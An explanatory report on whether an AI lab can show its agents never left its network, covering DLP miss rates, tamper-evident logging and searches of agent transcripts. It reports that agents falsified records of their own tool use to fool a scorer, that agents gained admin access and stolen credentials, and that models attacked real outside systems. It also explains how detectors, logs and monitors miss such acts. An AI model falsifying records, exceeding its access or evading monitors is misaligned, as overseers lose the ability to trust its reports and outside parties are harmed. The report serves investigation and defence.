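Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content in outgoing data and flags or blocks what it finds. In the few public tests of installed systems, it stopped between none and a quarter of the transfers that testers deliberately sent. The detectors inside the software can do much better on readable text, and one found 97% of what it was looking for. Much of the gap comes from how organisations set the software up and which traffic it can read. If nobody has tested a lab's DLP system, the lack of an alert is very weak evidence that no sensitive data left the network.

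### How the software recognises sensitive data

The simplest method is to look for patterns. A US Social Security number has nine digits in a known arrangement, and a credit card number includes a check digit that software can recalculate. Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, combines such patterns with a trained language model that recognises names. *Hardening x402* (2026), which uses Presidio to filter personal data out of AI agents' payment requests, explains that Presidio scores each match and discards those below a threshold that the operator sets. The scores are rules of thumb, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean a match has an 85% chance of being right. Google's cloud DLP service uses patterns and dictionaries. According to *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), both tools treat any match to a known pattern as sensitive, whatever the context.

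Other methods look for particular items instead of kinds of data. With exact matching, the software searches outgoing data for values the organisation has listed, such as its customers' account numbers. Document fingerprinting computes short codes from passages of a confidential document and looks for the same codes elsewhere. A trained classifier is less exact, since it estimates whether a file resembles examples of, say, source code or contracts.

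The software can also rely on labels that mark files as confidential. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022) warns that secrets can easily leak despite the protection if the data isn't classified properly. This is a particular problem with AI agents, because a file an agent has just written may have no label.

DLP software can run on a device, at the edge of a network or in a cloud service, and each option has gaps in coverage. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Data Loss Prevention*, its network product inspects web traffic but not email or traffic that the operator has exempted from inspection. Software on employees' laptops would not monitor agents whose commands run on cloud servers.

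All these methods look for outgoing data in a form the software is set up to recognize. Encryption removes the patterns and passages it could match, and other changes to the data's form can do the same. A system can flag every file it can't read, but a research network carries many legitimate files of that kind. DLP would have had a good chance of detecting the access key that OpenAI's agents put into readable web requests, if it had inspected the traffic and been set up to recognize the key's format. It would have had little chance of detecting the encrypted archive that went to Hugging Face.

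### What happened when testers sent data out

The most informative public tests come from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government agencies, who sent fake personal data out of their own agencies' networks. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program Increase the Risk* (2023) describes a test of the office that supports the commerce secretary. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) is about a cloud system that holds federal employees' records. The most recent report is the Environmental Protection Agency Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). People more often quote a 3% figure from Picus Security, which sells attack-simulation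 software.

| Test | What testers sent | Attempts | Stopped | What the result counts | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2023 | Fictitious personal records | More than 30 | 1 | Blocking and alerts | US government |
| Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General, 2024 | Fictitious personal records | More than 100 | 0 | Blocking and alerts | US government |
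| EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026 | Emails with fabricated personal data | 4 | 1 | Blocking | US government |
| Picus Security, 2025 | Simulated data theft | Part of 160 million simulations of all kinds | 3% | Blocking | Picus and its customers |

The Interior test lasted a week and ended with a transfer designed to set off an alarm, which drew no response. In all, the testers sent out more than 30 million records. If the software had inspected the content of this traffic and recognised even one record in a million, it would have found about 30, so the problem was almost certainly coverage or configuration rather than detector accuracy. The department had never tested these controls on the system. The network's controls on destinations did work on the same system, blocking all of the testers' dozens of attempts to contact websites known to be malicious.

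At the Environmental Protection Agency, the tool blocked one of four emails, and that one contained obviously fake data, such as a Social Security number made up entirely of ones. Staff said nobody had customised the tool for the data in the other three, and the vendor said it looked for certain keywords as well as number patterns. With only four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the blocking rate runs from about 1% to 81%. The agency's overall security programme still received the second-highest of five ratings, "managed and measurable", so a good programme rating is poor evidence that the DLP tool works.

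In the Commerce test, the software raised an alert when it blocked a transfer, but the team that ran it took no action and didn't pass the alert on. The team blamed a lack of staff with cybersecurity knowledge. If the figure counted only alerts that led to a response, it would be zero.

Another Department of Commerce report, the Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), describes a test that can't count towards a miss rate because the bureau tested had no DLP software. Testers took more than 100,000 fictitious records from the bureau, which oversees export controls, and nobody noticed at the time.

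*Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (TIGTA, 2024) describes a test of the IRS's DLP software with mock taxpayer data. The important details are redacted, so the published report shows only that the software stopped some of the data and let some out. The software also recorded 95,491 incidents in outgoing transmissions in 2023, but that count can't be turned into a miss rate without knowing how many sensitive transmissions went undetected. The IRS already had DLP when a contractor stole the tax records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and gave them to a news organisation.

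### The 3% figure from Picus

Picus's press release of August 2025 confirms that only "3% of data theft attempts were blocked". The year before, the figure was 9%, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. SecurityBrief UK reported that Picus's customers ran the simulations on their own working networks, using Picus's platform. That is more realistic than laboratory testing, but the customers were not a random sample of organisations, and Picus sells security testing, so it benefits when defences look weak.

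The 3% is the share of attempts that were blocked. Some of the other 97% may still have been detected, because a network can let a transfer through and raise an alert. Across all types of attack in the report, 14% of attempts raised an alert. The 3% may also include transfers blocked by a firewall or another control rather than by DLP.

The 2026 edition, published in August, covers more than 338 million simulations. Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*, reports that overall prevention rose to 69% and organisations blocked 37% of attackers' actions after a successful login. Neither number updates the 3%, because both include many actions other than data theft.

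### How good are the detectors?

Academic tests usually give a detector a set of files and measure its recall, the share of sensitive items it finds in the data it gets to read. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach wanted to remove personal data from 400,000 scanned documents. They tried four detectors on 1,773 documents that people had already checked by hand. Presidio identified 97% of the documents with Social Security numbers, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive data that the researchers cared about. The researchers used the manual annotations instead.

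Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, where it found 7% of the most sensitive items and 2% of those that appeared only in part. The general-purpose language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive items, and newer models may do better. Presidio's two results probably differ largely because a Social Security number has a fixed format and many other sensitive facts don't.

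For an AI lab, tests with passwords and access keys are more relevant. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools that search source code for them. It reports that GitHub's scanner had a precision of 75%, meaning that three quarters of its alarms were correct, but a recall of only 6%. The second number is doubtful. The study also gives the scanner an F1 score of 48%, and F1 is a combination of precision P and recall R:

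F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 75% and an F1 of 48% imply a recall of about 35%, so at least one of the study's figures for precision, recall and F1 must be wrong. The study's figures for another tool, Gitleaks, imply a recall of about 86%, but more than half of its alarms were false. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%.

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested three tools on two sets of 400 artificial credentials. GitHub Autopilot found all of them, Gitleaks found 80% of one set and 90% of the other, and TruffleHog found 60% of both. In a separate comparison, TruffleHog's detection rate ranged from 67% to 100% depending on how the researchers arranged the test files, and was 83% in the most realistic arrangement. The paper does not rank the tools. These tools search stored code, and their recall on an agent's live traffic could be quite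 different.

A recall figure also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flagged everything would have 100% recall. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore compares detectors at settings where each wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Even at that rate, a lab would get about 1,000 false alarms for every million messages it checked.

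### Tests that vendors pay for

DLP vendors have also published tests, often run by commercial laboratories. RSA commissioned The Tolly Group's *RSA® DLP Network Competitive Evaluation of Content Detection Accuracy*, which compared RSA's product with one from Symantec. Trend Micro announced that its software had beaten McAfee's in another Tolly test, which Symantec and Websense had declined to join. Kaspersky paid AV-TEST to measure how well products detect German identity numbers and bank cards.

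Sponsored tests can be careful. AV-TEST, for example, generated valid numbers, put them into ten types of document and also measured false alarms. But a sponsor can influence which rivals and kinds of data a test includes, and can choose not to publish a bad result. The laboratory also tests a product configured for the purpose, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency's tool had never been customised.

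In 2015, Gugelmann, Studerus and colleagues tested three DLP products that had received very high marks elsewhere (*Can Content-Based Data Loss Prevention Solutions Prevent Data Leakage in Web Traffic?*). They found that the products protected against accidental leaks but attackers could bypass them. The products have changed since then, but the distinction between accidental and deliberate leaks still matters for agents. An agent that carelessly includes a key in a request resembles an employee making a mistake, and one that is trying to hide the key resembles an attacker. A lab usually can't know in advance which kind it will face.

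### What can a lab conclude if there was no alert?

No single miss rate applies, because results depend heavily on the configuration, the data and the test design, and organisations that use DLP seldom publish their own measurements. None of the tests described here sent model weights or used an AI agent as the sender. *Hardening x402* comes closest, but it deals with personal data in agents' payments, not a lab's secrets.

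For an installed but untested system, the best-supported range for sensitivity is 0–25%, based on the three government tests. At 25%, the lack of an alert would lower the probability that the agent left the network from a prior of 5% to 3.8%, and at 0% it would not change it. Three agencies are a small sample, and the hundred misses at Interior came from one system with one configuration, so they are closer to one failure than to a hundred independent ones. A well-run lab may do much better, but it would have to test its own system to show this.

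A sensitivity of 60–100% is more reasonable for a key in a standard format if the lab can show that the software inspected the traffic in readable form and was set up to detect such keys. Because the lab knows its own keys, it can also search for exact matches, which should work well as long as the keys aren't altered before they leave the network. For data in a form that the software can't read, the lab should assume a sensitivity close to zero.

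Data-loss-prevention tools are a poor way to rule out that model weights left the network. The patterns they usually use to detect personal data don't match weights, and a fingerprint of the weight files helps only if the copy keeps the same form. The volume of outgoing traffic is much better evidence.

Before reporting that there was no alert, the lab should check the software's own records, because at Commerce there was an alert that nobody had acted on. It also needs to confirm that the software was running the whole time and that nobody deleted its alerts. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool in July, so a lab can't assume either.

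## Can the logs be trusted?

A lab can use cryptography to show that nobody has changed a log entry since a machine wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the machine recorded every event. The lab therefore needs other records to support even a well-protected log before using it to argue that an agent never left the network.

### Four ways a log can fail

Log integrity is the assurance that records are complete and that nobody has altered, deleted or forged them. Suppose an agent sent an access key to an outside website in May, and an investigator who searches the logs in August finds no sign of it. The log may have failed in one of four ways:

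1. The system never recorded the connection, perhaps because it went through an exit that nobody monitored.
2. The record expired, meaning that the lab deleted it on schedule before August.
3. Someone altered or deleted the record after the system wrote it.
4. The record was false when the system wrote it. For example, it might name a destination that the agent never contacted.

The search finds nothing in all four cases, but investigators are more likely to notice the first two. They can find out which exits the lab monitors and how long it keeps its logs, then lower their estimate of how much the search covered. A log with altered or false entries, however, can look complete.

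### How a hash chain reveals a change

A digest, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from data of any length. With a good hash function, changing one character of the data gives a completely different digest, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same one. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's digest from the entry itself and the digest before it. If Dⱼ is the content of entry j, Yⱼ is its digest and H is the hash function, then

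Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

Real digests are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version follows the same steps. Suppose a log has three entries, each giving the number of megabytes an agent sent out. To get each digest, multiply the previous digest by 7, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For the first entry, use 0 as the previous digest.

| Entry | Megabytes sent | Original digest | Digest if entry 1 is 2 instead of 12 |
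|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 32 | 59 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 55 |

The second digest, for example, is 32, the remainder when 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 is divided by 97. If someone changes the first entry from 12 to 2 and leaves the digests alone, an auditor who recomputes the first digest will get 2 instead of the recorded 12. If the forger replaces that digest too, the second will no longer match, and the same is true of each later digest in turn.

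A forger with full control of the log can recompute all the digests, so the auditor needs a copy of the last one, 60, that the forger can't reach. That single number is enough to check the whole log. (In the toy version, a forger could adjust a later entry to bring the last digest back to 60. A real hash function makes this infeasible.)

The safe copy must also be recent. If the auditor has only the second digest, a forger can remove the third entry without detection, because the first two still form a valid chain. An intruder who has just broken in will often want to remove the latest entries.

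A hash chain can't detect an entry that was wrong when it was first recorded. If the agent sent 45 megabytes and the logging program recorded 5, the digests will still match.

### Protecting entries from before a break-in

Another way to stop a forger from recomputing the digests is to make the check depend on a secret key. But the logging machine needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed forward integrity, the property that an intruder who takes over a machine can't change its earlier log entries without being detected.

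Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a computationally cheap way to achieve this. Their conference paper on the method, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses its current key to compute an authentication code for the new digest. It then hashes the key to get the next one,

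Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and permanently erases the old key. Computing the next key is easy, but nobody can work backwards to an earlier one. An intruder who arrives after the third entry finds only the key for the fourth, and can't produce valid codes for altered versions of the first three. The trusted machine kept the original key, so it can recompute all the later ones and check every code.

The intruder can still delete old entries but can't forge convincing replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the gap at its next check. A special closing entry also lets it detect whether someone has cut off the end of a finished log.

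Entries from after the break-in have no such protection, because the machine will then write "whatever the attacker wants it to write", as Schneier and Kelsey put it. For example, agents gained administrator control of OpenAI's package service on 26 June. A forward-secure log on the service would have protected the entries about the agents' first outside requests, in late May and early June, against undetected changes. From 26 June until OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, the agents could have influenced what it recorded about them.

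### Audits that don't rely on the lab's honesty

Forward-secure logs assume that the logging machine records events correctly until somebody breaks in. This assumption is unreliable if the owner may want to rewrite the log, and a lab accused of losing control of an agent has an obvious motive to do so. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a log whose operator nobody has to trust. Each time the operator adds an event, it publishes a signed digest of the entire log, and outside auditors can demand proof that the log still matches the earlier digests.

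These proofs would be very long with an ordinary hash chain, because an auditor has to go through every entry between two checks. Crosby and Wallach arrange the digests in a tree instead. In a log with four entries, the program hashes the first and second together, then the third and fourth, and combines the two results into a single digest at the top. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator needs to supply only that entry, the digest of the fourth, and the combined digest of the first two. The auditor computes the top digest from these and compares it with the published one.

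Doubling the number of events adds only one more digest to the proof. A log of 80 million events needs a tree of about 27 levels, and the prototype's proof for one event in a log that size was 3 kilobytes. According to Crosby and Wallach, a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if another machine produced the signatures.

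A second type of proof confirms that the current log contains everything that was in an earlier version, unchanged. Both types of proof can expose tampering only if someone asks for them. Auditors also need to compare the published digests they have received, because a dishonest operator could show each of them a different log.

This design is already widely used. It underlies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates websites use to prove their identity (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). An AI lab could benefit without making its logs public, because a digest reveals practically nothing about the entries. If OpenAI had published one digest of its logs every day from May, outside investigators in August could have checked whether anyone had changed the logs in the meantime.

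The tree also lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. Investigators can then distinguish routine deletion from a cover-up, though they can't recover the deleted entries. As with a hash chain, the proofs don't show whether an entry was true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could "insert garbage" into the log, which the tree would then preserve.

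### Copies and second records

A machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one can send each log entry there immediately. Schneier and Kelsey consider their own scheme worthwhile only where this isn't possible. They also point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

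If the machine sends its entries every ten minutes, an intruder can destroy up to ten minutes of entries before the machine sends them. The copy is also at risk if an intruder gains access to the accounts that control it. For example, a copy that accepted any of the credentials OpenAI's agents read on 19 July would have been at risk. The copy is safer if the sending machine can add entries but can't edit or delete them, and if different staff administer the two systems.

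The best way to check whether a log entry is true is to compare it with a record of the same event from a different machine. A copy of the entry is not enough, because it repeats any false information in the original. An agent may falsify the record of a command it ran in its sandbox, but a firewall on another machine can still record the connection that the command made. The agent would have to control both machines to make the two records agree.

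A lab can detect missing log entries by numbering each entry at its source and having every source send a regular signal that it is still running. A missing number or signal shows that logging has failed, but these checks can't find a network exit where nobody installed logging.

| Safeguard | Event never recorded | Record expired | Record altered or deleted | Record false when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
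| Hash chain, with a recent digest kept elsewhere | No help | No help | Detects it | No help |
| Forward-secure keys | No help | No help | Detects it for entries from before a break-in | No help |
| Tree-structured log with outside auditors | No help | Can prove that only agreed deletions took place | Detects it | No help |
| Immediate copy on a separately administered system | No help | Helps if the lab keeps the copy longer | Preserves the original entry | No help |
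| Longer retention | No help | Postpones it | No help | No help |
| Numbered entries and regular signals | Detects interruptions in logging | No help | Can reveal missing entries | No help |
| Second record from a different machine | May fill the gap | May fill the gap | May reveal it | May reveal it |

### A stolen key with no record of the theft

In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group operating from China had obtained one of its signing keys. The group used the key to forge tokens that gave it access to email accounts, including those of senior US government officials.

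Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) reports that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which mistakenly included the key. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and the company's credential scans didn't detect the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

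Microsoft said that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence of the final step, in which the hackers took the key. It called this route "the most probable mechanism", but did not hedge the earlier steps in the same way. In March 2024, it added that it had "not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

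The missing logs are not evidence for or against that hypothesis, because a search can't detect anything in records that no longer exist. Microsoft could still be sure that the key had left, because the hackers had used it. If an AI agent sent out a key that nobody ever used, a lab with expired logs might never know.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated serious cyber incidents, criticised Microsoft in 2024 for much more than its logs. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes its findings that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board's first reason was a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Keeping logs for longer would not have prevented those errors, but it might have revealed which of them exposed the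 key.

More than two years passed between the crash and Microsoft's disclosure. Keeping every log for that long is expensive, but a lab can suspend scheduled deletion at the first sign of trouble. If OpenAI had done so after the port-sweep alarm on 27 June, any log normally kept for at least 32 days would still have covered the agents' first unpermitted internet access in May. OpenAI did preserve the package service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July.

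### Logs that never arrived

Business Insider reported that Microsoft had failed to collect log data consistently for several cloud services between 2 and 19 September 2024. The cause was a bug in what Microsoft calls a monitoring agent, an ordinary program that uploads logs. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to look for attacks. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that the loss was unrelated to a security compromise.

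Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* adds that Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and began restarting the software periodically, which was only a partial fix. CISO2CISO, quoting Microsoft's review, says the problem ended on 3 October for some services. According to the review, engineers had exposed the bug while fixing another in the log collection service.

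The logs were "partially incomplete", which can be more misleading than having no logs. A customer who saw some sign-ins from mid-September could easily have assumed that the rest were there too. Sequence numbers or a hash chain started at each source would have exposed the gap, but a hash chain started at Microsoft's central logging platform would have passed every check, because nobody had altered the entries that arrived.

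Many AI labs rent computers from cloud companies and may depend on logs that those companies collect. If a lab searches its Microsoft Entra logs for a given month and finds no suspicious sign-ins, it can say only that there were none in the records it received.

### Falsified records in OpenAI's transcripts

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR and Redwood's review of about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is the record of one agent run, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the results returned. In at least 96 of the transcripts (over 7%), an agent had made the record of its tool use differ from what had happened.

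All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. In the reasoning the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. They wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. But a false record can mislead an investigator whatever the agent's reason for making it.

The true number is probably higher than 96, because the AI model that the researchers used to search for falsified records missed several cases they already knew about. An earlier search for deception hadn't picked up this kind of falsification at all. Large or subtle falsification would presumably have been harder to find, so finding none is only moderate evidence that there was none.

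Wijk and colleagues have a better argument for this conclusion. They think there is a large gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that could erase all evidence of itself, and they would have expected to see some cases in between. This is plausible because the agents improved their methods step by step and shared the results on the message board. The argument is less persuasive for an agent that did not share a success, and the researchers did not search the board thoroughly for messages announcing a success.

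The 7% figure comes from transcripts that OpenAI selected because they contained signs of the intrusion or of the message board. These agents were unusually likely to have broken rules, so the figure is not a rate for OpenAI's agents in general. But these agents' records matter most to a claim about leaving the network.

The researchers also looked for signs that agents had altered transcripts after the system wrote them. Agents often edited or deleted log files they could reach in their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism recorded. This shows the value of keeping a record where the agent can't reach it. The researchers found no case where an agent had succeeded in altering a transcript afterward, but they could not rule it out. Their review also did not cover 13 to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure and may have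 gained new ways to change records.

Agents could also have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board's contents, since they saw only failed attempts and the agents had little reason to do it, but they could not rule this out either.

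If OpenAI had stored a digest of each transcript on a separate system when the run ended, investigators could have recomputed the digests to determine whether anyone had altered the transcripts since. Digests would not have exposed the 96 known cases, because those records were already false when the system wrote them. To detect those, investigators would have needed a separate record of the commands that actually ran.

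OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, is more reassuring. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to conflict with the review, since the falsified records were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't say which logs it means.

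Even if the statement is correct, it provides limited assurance about these tests, because OpenAI's grader did not check the transcripts for cheating and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running. The statement also covers only attempts that OpenAI observed. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

OpenAI plans to add sensors on the machines that host its agents' sandboxes, and to monitor accounts, networks and administrative changes in the same way across its research systems. These measures could provide the second record that investigators lacked, as long as agents can't control the sensors. OpenAI's description of the plan doesn't specify who will be able to delete the sensors' records.

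## How much can a lab learn by searching its agents' transcripts?

A lab can search its agents' transcripts to find incidents that nobody noticed at the time, and it can usually tell which run was responsible. It learns much less from a search that finds nothing, because an incident may be in a transcript that the lab didn't search, or in one that a reviewer read without seeing anything wrong. Anthropic ran into both problems in 2026.

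### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. A week later, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all of them by 24 July. The incidents occurred in six runs of hacking exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In another, it published the malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, and in the remaining run it broke into an unrelated company's application.

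Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews only after its evaluations, and on only a sample of the transcripts. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything either, so without the search these incidents might never have been found.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) added a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up on the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. Claude then got into an outside party's machine, found a password that gave it administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

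The July search missed the January incident because it didn't include the transcript, not because the reviewer couldn't recognise a break-in. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had AI agents do the searching, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and a scan of them then found the incident.

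In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access", which sounds like a complete set. The September version describes them as runs "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". The incidents happened because Anthropic was wrong about which tests had internet access, so a lab in that position shouldn't use its own beliefs about access to decide which transcripts to search.

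The July post also said that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of these situations. The exfiltration claim, which denies sense 4, is well supported for the three incidents it covers, though not mainly by the transcripts. According to Anthropic, the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If the weights were on those systems, Claude had no way to copy them from the test environment.

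The part about escape is weaker because whether an attempt was deliberate depends on what Claude believed. In July, Anthropic accepted that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said. Transcripts are good evidence of the commands an agent issued, but the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

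### What does the wider search support?

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents started by other agents) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

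Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began this search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search was needed to find them. The new information was that a much wider search had found nothing else as serious. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely the search was to detect a fifth incident.

The four known incidents provide a rough test of the search. If it detects each incident with probability *r*, it will detect all four with probability *r*⁴, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.47. So at 95% confidence, finding all four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. At that rate, the search would miss a fifth incident more than half the time, and finding nothing new would be only 1.9 times as likely if there were no fifth incident as if there were one. If there were four more incidents, the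 search would still have an 8% chance of missing all of them.

Counting runs instead of incidents wouldn't help much. If the search found all seven runs involved, the lower bound would rise to 65%, but four of those runs were similar attacks on the same company, so they were hardly independent tests.

The calculation also assumes that the four incidents are a random sample of all incidents, and they aren't. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, and could have adjusted the search until it found them. They were also probably easier to find than most. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, all four incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, and Claude never tried to hide what it had done. A brief connection during ordinary coding work, or one that an agent tried to conceal, could be much harder to spot, so the detection rate for such incidents could be well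 below 47%.

The first scan may also have missed incidents. It flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts, and Claude never reviewed the other 472 million. A broader scan would miss fewer incidents but raise more false alarms, and people with too many alerts to check can dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

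Anthropic's sentence also doesn't rule out lesser incidents, because it covers only those "of similar or worse severity". An agent that made an unpermitted connection but didn't break into anything would still have left the network in sense 1. The sentence doesn't cover the tests at AISI, which Anthropic set aside for a separate assessment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

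The wider search is still a substantial improvement on the one in July, mainly in coverage, which is where the earlier search failed. It provides fairly good evidence that the transcripts contain no other long, open break-in like the four Anthropic knew about, but much less evidence about quieter incidents and none about runs outside the 481 million.

METR is investigating the four incidents under an agreement with Anthropic, but it appears not to have published any findings yet. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during them, and promised a more detailed update. Readers would need to know what the scan covered and how it was done to judge how much this means.

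### Measuring what a set of transcripts leaves out

When METR and Redwood investigated the OpenAI agents, they found a way to measure how complete their set of transcripts was. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, which included messages from agents whose transcripts they might not have. They could therefore pick messages from the board at random and count how many they traced to an author in their transcripts.

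OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for terms connected with the intrusion. They sampled 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages concerning the attack and estimated that the original transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

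OpenAI then used a simpler rule to choose a larger set, which included every transcript from the test and dates in question that mentioned the message board's location. The researchers now had about 1,300 transcripts in all, and they sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a particular agent, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only "a bit over 90%" of it because many had gaps.

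The researchers traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to a recorded action, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97% for the share of all messages they could trace. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' containers had reset and wiped recent activity, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with that range.

These figures apply only to the main message board. If an agent never posted there, its transcript could be missing without affecting the result. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package service, but some agents exchanged files on outside services instead.

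Transcripts covering 90% of the activity are very useful for reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents, since the important steps will usually appear in several of them. They are less useful for showing that no agent ever did a particular thing, because one short action could easily be in the missing 10%.

### How reliable are AI reviewers?

Labs have to use AI to search this much text. Many of the OpenAI transcripts were millions of tokens long, and Wijk and colleagues had six days at the company's offices, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented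 differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The AI-written account didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to check the account, it replied that the account may have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

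GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, and it made up about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

Anthropic found a related problem when it ran one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on the three July incidents. The monitor used a Claude model and a second filter that checked the model's results. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the run with the malicious package, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the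 instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

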